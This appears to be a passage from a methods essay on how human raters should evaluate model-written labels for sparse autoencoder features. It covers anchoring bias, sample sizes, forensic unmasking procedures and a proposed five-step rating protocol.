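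It is uncertain what share of SAE feature labels are right. The three experts who used DECODE ended with 45% to 51% of the features classed as well explained, which would give raters almost no reason to favor accepting or rejecting labels. But most of those verdicts came from the classifier, which wasn't very accurate. The best criterion also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Even with 70% of labels right, a neutral criterion would be best if accepting a wrong label did 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

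Leaning towards acceptance can make a rater more accurate but the rating less useful as evidence. Forensic scientists call this the criminalist's paradox. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, modelled the decisions of fingerprint examiners using data from a large accuracy study. At their usual threshold, examiners were about 500 times as likely to report a match when two prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. If the threshold dropped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, that ratio would fall to about 250. An examiner who lowers the threshold after hearing that the suspect confessed may be right more often, but a jury that hears about both the confession and the match will count the confession twice, because it also influenced the examiner's decision.

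The same ratio for labels is H/F. An evidence-first rater is 80/20 = 4 times as likely to accept a correct label as a decoy, and a label-first rater is 90/40 = 2.25 times as likely. Suppose researchers already believe that 70% of the labels are right, or odds of 7 to 3. After an evidence-first rater accepts a label, the odds are 7/3 × 4, a probability of 90%. After a label-first rater accepts it, they are 7/3 × 2.25, or 84%. If researchers treated the two groups' verdicts as interchangeable because the groups were about equally accurate, they would be too confident in the labels that label-first raters accepted. A rejection is stronger evidence when it comes from a label-first rater, who is 6 times as likely to reject a decoy as a correct label, compared with 4 times for an evidence-first rater. This is because a rater inclined to say yes has probably seen a good reason to say no.

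Results from other tasks support keeping the human judgement separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. It compared people who received AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answered independently and a second person settled any disagreement. The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, although it needed an extra person for many cases. Independent people can still make the same mistakes as the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time.

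### How many judgements would it take?

Take the invented rates for decoys, 20% acceptance in one group and 40% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent judgements:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, since a lenient rater will be lenient about most decoys. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation that comes from differences between raters. If it is 0.1 and each rater judges ten decoys, the number of decoy judgements has to rise by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 150 per group. Each group would then need 15 raters, who would each also judge ten correct labels.

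This is a small study by the standards of the annotation experiments, and it could show that label-first raters accept more labels without ruling out a serious loss of discrimination. Detecting the shift in c from 0 to −0.51 would take about 64 independent judgements of correct labels and 64 of decoys in each group, but detecting the drop in d′ from 1.68 to 1.53 would take about 3,100 of each. With 79 of each, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ would extend about 0.65 in either direction.

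The analysis also has to allow for differences between raters and between features. Kim and colleagues found that their experts disagreed mainly because some were stricter than others about whether a feature was well explained or had no pattern. A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of difference:

z(chance of acceptance) = a + b × correct + g × first + h × correct × first + rater + feature

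Here "correct" is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a decoy, and "first" is 1 for label-first raters and 0 for the others. In the invented data, b is the evidence-first group's d′ of 1.68, g is the 0.59 rise in z(F) for decoys, and h is the −0.15 change in d′. The last two terms are random effects, which allow for some raters being more lenient than others and some features' labels being easier to accept. The model should also let the effect of order vary by feature, since order may affect ratings of literal and abstract labels quite differently. Adding raters can't make up for having too few features. A thousand people judging the same 20 features would give a precise estimate of the effect for those 20 but a poor one for the rest of the dictionary.

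### What would count against inflation?

The inflation hypothesis predicts that label-first raters will accept more decoys. If they don't, that counts against the hypothesis, provided that the estimate is precise. Suppose both groups accept 20% of the decoys. With 79 independent judgements per group, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 12 percentage points either way, so a sizeable effect would still be possible. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 490 independent judgements per group, or about 930 if each rater made ten judgements and the intraclass correlation were the same.

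Label-first raters might also accept fewer correct labels, as the harsh verdicts in the DECODE study suggest. If they accepted more correct labels (say 90%) but no more decoys (still 20%), the average rating would rise, but d′ would also rise, from 1.68 to 2.12, because the label had helped them see real patterns.

If the effect appeared when raters knew nothing about how reliable the labels were but vanished when they were told that half were wrong, reasonable trust in the labelling model would explain it better than anchoring. Ratings in ordinary spot checks could still be too high, but researchers could reduce the problem by changing the instructions.

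The bias could also be in the evidence-first group. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had formed their own view and then received contrary AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a criterion (c) of 0.63, a strong reluctance to accept. Evidence-first raters who defend their own interpretations in this way might accept only 60% of correct labels and 10% of decoys, while label-first raters accept 80% and 20%. The order effect would then be positive for both kinds of label, as the inflation hypothesis predicts. But the label-first raters would have a criterion of 0, compared with 0.51 for the evidence-first raters, and would be right more often (80% of the time compared with 75%).

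## Which rating procedures limit the bias, and at what cost?

Until that experiment is done, researchers can limit the bias by hiding the label, hiding the activations, or withholding the label until the rater has written an interpretation. This choice also determines what the score measures.

### Hiding the label

Raters can't be swayed by a label if the task never shows them one. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder detection task, raters see four texts that activate the feature and one, the intruder, that doesn't, and they pick the odd one out. To avoid giving the answer away, Paulo and Belrose took the four activating texts from the same tenth of the feature's activation range and chose an intruder that activates other features. They highlighted the words on which the feature was active in the activating texts, and a similar number of random words in the intruder, so that raters couldn't find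 it by looking for the unmarked text.

Accuracy averaged 65% but varied widely. It rose to 78% on the texts with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, not far from the 20% expected from guessing. The scores for single features are rough because people saw only 10 to 20 sets for each. On 15 sets, a feature with a true rate of 65% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 90%.

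The rater's own early guesses can still cause mistakes. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the features so that sets for the same feature rarely came in a row, which should have made it harder to carry a theme from one set to the next. Many intruders must also have differed from the other texts in topic. A rater who thinks only "something legal" can spot a recipe among four court judgments without noticing that all four have omitted citations.

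The main drawback is that the task doesn't evaluate any label, but it is easy to automate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, although people usually gave higher scores. The scores of two people who rated 40 features separately had a correlation of 0.87. Neither the people nor the model had read a label, so a shared label can't explain why they agreed.

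Similar tests with images came earlier. Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the choice harder in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a different patch in each of two copies of one photograph and asked which copy activated the unit more. The 323 online workers were right 66% to 68% of the time when they had nine reference images. A control group with no reference images was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

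People in the control group, who knew nothing about the unit, beat the 50% chance level by ten points, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object would matter most. The reference images added only six to eight points. Without the control group, the whole gain over chance would have looked like understanding of the unit. Tests that use labels need the same control but usually lack it.

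### Hiding the activations

Researchers can test a label by having raters use it to make predictions instead of asking their opinion of it. The two-text test in *SAEExplainer* works this way, and its annotators didn't know which method had written each label. They gave 43.67 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's, and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default labels.

Generous raters can't inflate these scores, because they have to pick exactly one text, and their choice stays the same if reading the label makes both texts look like better matches. Because the two texts are similar, the choice also exposes labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "coding syntax and elements related to web development", while SAEExplainer's label names the Dart programming language. A rater who read the broad label above a page of Dart code would probably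 accept it. But when a language model wrote a text to match that label, about an HTML template, the text did not activate the feature at all. The broad label would not help a rater choose between a passage of Dart and a passage of HTML.

However, the test had no group that chose between the texts without seeing a label, so some answers might have been correct even without the labels. With 50 features, the difference of three answers between Claude and SAEExplainer could well be due to chance. The test also used only texts with high activation or none, so a label could score well without describing the feature's weaker activations.

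Oikarinen and colleagues collected many more judgements per label in their crowdsourcing study. Their raters saw a label with 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept, without knowing which ones activated the neuron. The researchers then correlated these answers with the neuron's activations. Here too, raters who interpret the label generously don't raise its score.

Doing this for a whole test set of 50,000 images, with three raters for each, would cost about $600 per label. Most of that money would pay people to confirm that a picture of a boat contains no lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose the images that would tell them most:

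chance of choosing an image ∝ |activation × estimated match|

Both quantities are relative to their averages. The estimated match comes from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. An image that the neuron responds to and that SigLIP thinks fits the label is therefore much more likely to reach a rater. To undo this favouritism, each answer gets a weight:

weight = chance under random sampling / chance actually used

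An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen counts for a twentieth as much. This method needed only about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

At the 13% error rate they measured, Bayes' rule combines the raters' answers like this:

odds that the concept is present = odds before × (0.87/0.13)^(yes votes − no votes)

If the concept appears in 1% of images and two raters say yes, the odds that it is present are 1/99 × 44.8, or about 0.45, which is a probability of only 31%. If the probability from SigLIP were already 50%, the same two votes would raise it to 98%.

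The final study used two raters and 90 images per label, at a cost of 72 cents. In a trial with real raters, estimates based on this much data were typically 12% to 16% away from the true correlation. Rating texts would cost more because a person can check a photograph faster than a paragraph.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. A vague label could lead two raters to the same mistake, and their wrong votes would then look like strong evidence. The 13% error rate is also probably too low for labels like "missing", because it came from neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

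Using SigLIP's estimates as the starting odds makes the human evaluation depend partly on a model. This could favor the method whose labels scored best, because that method used SigLIP to write them. But its labels also scored best on both networks when the researchers started from the same odds for every image, so its top ranking doesn't depend on this choice.

### Holding the label back

Prediction tests don't show whether people find a label clear or would choose it themselves. Researchers who want those opinions can ask for them once the rater has read the evidence, as Kim and colleagues recommended after the DECODE study.

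Forensic scientists call this order linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down what it shows and how confident they are before seeing the suspect's sample. They may revise these notes later but must document every change. A change to a confident judgement calls for extra checks, such as a review by another examiner.

Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that examiners who see the suspect's sample first use it as their starting point and look for it in the evidence. Dror also recommends that jurors hear a recording before they read its transcript, because suggested words can change what people hear, as they did for the students who heard "I saw Satan" in a reversed poem.

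An expanded version of the procedure covers everything else an examiner might learn about the case. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned this into a worksheet in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. Feature raters would presumably see the texts first, then the label, then the automated scores and the name of the labelling model, if they need those last two at all.

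*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These studies show that forensic examiners need some protection from bias, but they don't test whether unmasking solves the problem.

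*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed record of examiners working in this order. In the study, 170 examiners marked the details of a print of unknown origin, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits, before the software showed them a second print for comparison. They could still change their marks after seeing the second print, and the software recorded each change.

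When fingerprint examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted points marked on the first print 90.3% of the time. Every examiner changed some marks. Writing the evidence down first didn't stop the second print from influencing how they read the first.

Some of these changes were probably improvements. Examiners who did not declare a match added points more often when the two prints came from the same finger. A second print can help an examiner notice a real detail they had missed, as a good label can help a rater. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added nearly all the matching points after seeing the second print. Similarly, when the FBI wrongly linked a print from the 2004 Madrid bombings to an American lawyer, the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven original points to fit the lawyer's print.

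Ulery and colleagues had no group that saw both prints from the start, so their study can't show whether the procedure reduces errors. It does show that a written record makes large revisions visible. Suppose a rater describes a feature as "court cases", reads the label "missing", and then reports omissions in every text. The rater may now understand the feature or may be seeing what the label suggests. In either case, a second person should check the revision.

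### Raters who won't let go

The opposite danger is that raters who see the evidence first will defend what they wrote. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first seldom changed an answer, whereas the fingerprint examiners revised their notes almost every time they declared a match. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the examiners could add a point to a drawing without admitting a mistake. A rating form could therefore ask raters to add to their interpretation after they see the label, instead of asking whether they were wrong.

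*WhoSaidIt* describes evidence-first annotation at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Annotators judged what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent. One annotator per language labelled the sentences without seeing a model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the labels that differed from the model's answers, and kept the annotator's label if the case remained unclear.

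That rule limits the model's influence, but it also preserves some of the annotator's mistakes, which can be common. In Duolingo's older annotations, people often found only about half of the sentences that deserved a given label, although this figure comes from a sample that the researchers filled with disputed cases. The company didn't compare its procedure with one that shows the model's answer first, so nobody knows how much anchoring it prevented.

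Giving the disputed cases to a different reviewer is probably the best part of the procedure, since someone who didn't write the first answer has less reason to defend it. It also takes more work, because the new reviewer has to read evidence that the first one already read.

*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes another safeguard from forensic science, the evidence line-up, in which an examiner has to pick the right reference sample from a group that includes foils. A feature rater could write an interpretation and then choose among four labels, three of them decoys. Researchers would then have an accuracy score to compare with the 25% expected from guessing, as well as the rater's opinion. But the line-up only shows that a label is better than the decoys, so a rater could choose "legal text" just because the other three labels were about cookery.

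Rating a feature from the evidence before seeing its proposed label is also harder. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post, argues that grading before seeing a machine's score removes anchoring but leaves people with slow, tedious work and little support, so their grades vary widely. It cites a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues in which people refined their criteria as they graded. A feature rater's standard for a score of 4 may therefore change between the first feature and the hundredth, so it would help to have raters practice on some features first and to randomize the order of the rest.

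### Making raters stop and think

An easier approach is to keep showing the label first but change how people respond to it. Just asking them to be fair doesn't seem to work. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters crime. Telling them to be unbiased made no difference, but they were less biased when they asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had gone in the opposite direction.

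In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested whether a similar instruction reduces anchoring. Car experts estimated a used car's value after hearing a high or low figure. The figure had less influence on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

Thinking of an alternative may not be enough, though. Koehler and Harvey's participants were no less confident in the supplied answer after writing down a rival one. The car experts, by contrast, had to find reasons against the figure. For feature rating, this suggests asking "which of these texts fits the label worst?" instead of "what else could the label be?" Nobody seems to have tested either question on feature raters.

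Interfaces can also slow people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice before seeing them and then decide whether to change it.

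The table shows how workers did at finding the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of workers who followed it by 16 percentage points (0.36 standard deviations) and raised correct answers by 0.66 standard deviations. But workers with no AI still did far better on these questions, so most of the harm remained.

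Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the rest by roughly five points. That trade doesn't help a person choosing dinner, but it might help in a spot check of labels, because the researchers want raters who can tell right labels from wrong ones, and a rater who accepts every label is useless for that however good the labels are.

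The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second wait may work as well as making a choice first, the design that resembles evidence-first rating. But the comparison is too small to rule out a real difference.

Workers found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Workers who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its AI was wrong, so raters' comments are a poor guide to which rating form to use.

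Forcing also helped some people more than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't both got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only those who enjoy it clearly improved at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Paid raters working through hundreds of labels may be more like those who don't.

### A protocol for 100 features

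These procedures work better together because each can catch problems that another misses. Suppose a team wants to check a model's labels for 100 features drawn at random from an SAE's dictionary. For each feature, the team sets aside texts that the labelling model never saw. It also mixes in decoy labels for extra features to see how often raters accept a wrong label. The hours in the table are estimates for the 100 real labels, based on the time needed to read the texts.

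| Step | What the rater does | What the rater can't see | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd one out | A language model judges 50 sets of five texts per feature. People judge ten sets for each of 20 features as a check. | The label | 2 |
| 2. Read and write | Three raters per feature read 12 activating texts, write an interpretation and say how confident they are. | The label, its source and all scores | 10 |
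| 3. Reveal and rate | The same raters see the label, mark the text it fits worst, add to their notes if they want to, and rate the fit. | The label's source and all scores | 5 |
| 4. Use the label | Two new raters read the label and 20 new texts, and mark those it applies to. Ten texts activate the feature, and ten are similar but inactive. | Which texts activate the feature | 10 |
| 5. Second look | Somebody new reviews features where the notes changed a lot or steps 3 and 4 disagree. | Who wrote which interpretation | 3 |

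For feature 10361, the raters in step 2 might write "things left out" and then give the label "missing" a 4. If the raters in step 4 mark eight of the ten activating texts and one of the other texts, the label passes both tests.

The label "legal text" might also get a 4. But if the inactive texts were contracts and judgments without omitted citations, the raters in step 4 might mark all ten activating texts and nine of the inactive ones. The ratings alone would not show that the label also fits texts that don't activate the feature.

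The most suspicious result would be a feature that scores close to 20% in step 1 but still gets high ratings in step 3, because raters would be approving a label for a pattern that people can't find without the label. Step 4 can help decide whether those raters are right. If the label describes a real pattern, new raters should be able to use it to pick out the activating texts.

These results will be rough for any one feature. With ten texts of each kind, a gap of 70 points between activating and inactive texts could be off by about 30 points in either direction. If 70 of the 100 sampled labels passed, the pass rate for the full dictionary would probably be between 61% and 79%.

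Only parts of this protocol have been tried on features:

- **Step 1** follows Paulo and Belrose closely, although they were their own raters and used features from a small language model.
- **Step 4** combines the similar texts from SAEExplainer with the item-by-item judgements that Oikarinen and colleagues collected for images. Both tasks gave usable scores, but nobody has tested this combination on text features, or measured how well it resists the influence of an early label.
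- **Steps 2 and 3** rely on evidence from other tasks. The X-ray experiment supports holding the suggestion back, and the fingerprint study supports keeping a record of changes. The request to mark the worst-fitting text is a guess based on the experiments with death-penalty studies and used cars.
- **Step 5** borrows from Duolingo's workflow and from the second-person procedure that Berger and colleagues studied.

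The whole protocol would take about 30 hours, whereas three raters working at the DECODE experts' pace of about 45 seconds per feature could give every label a quick score in less than four hours. A team that has only ten hours should probably run step 4 alone, because it tests the label directly, can catch labels that are too broad, and gives a rater who favors the label little opportunity to improve its score.
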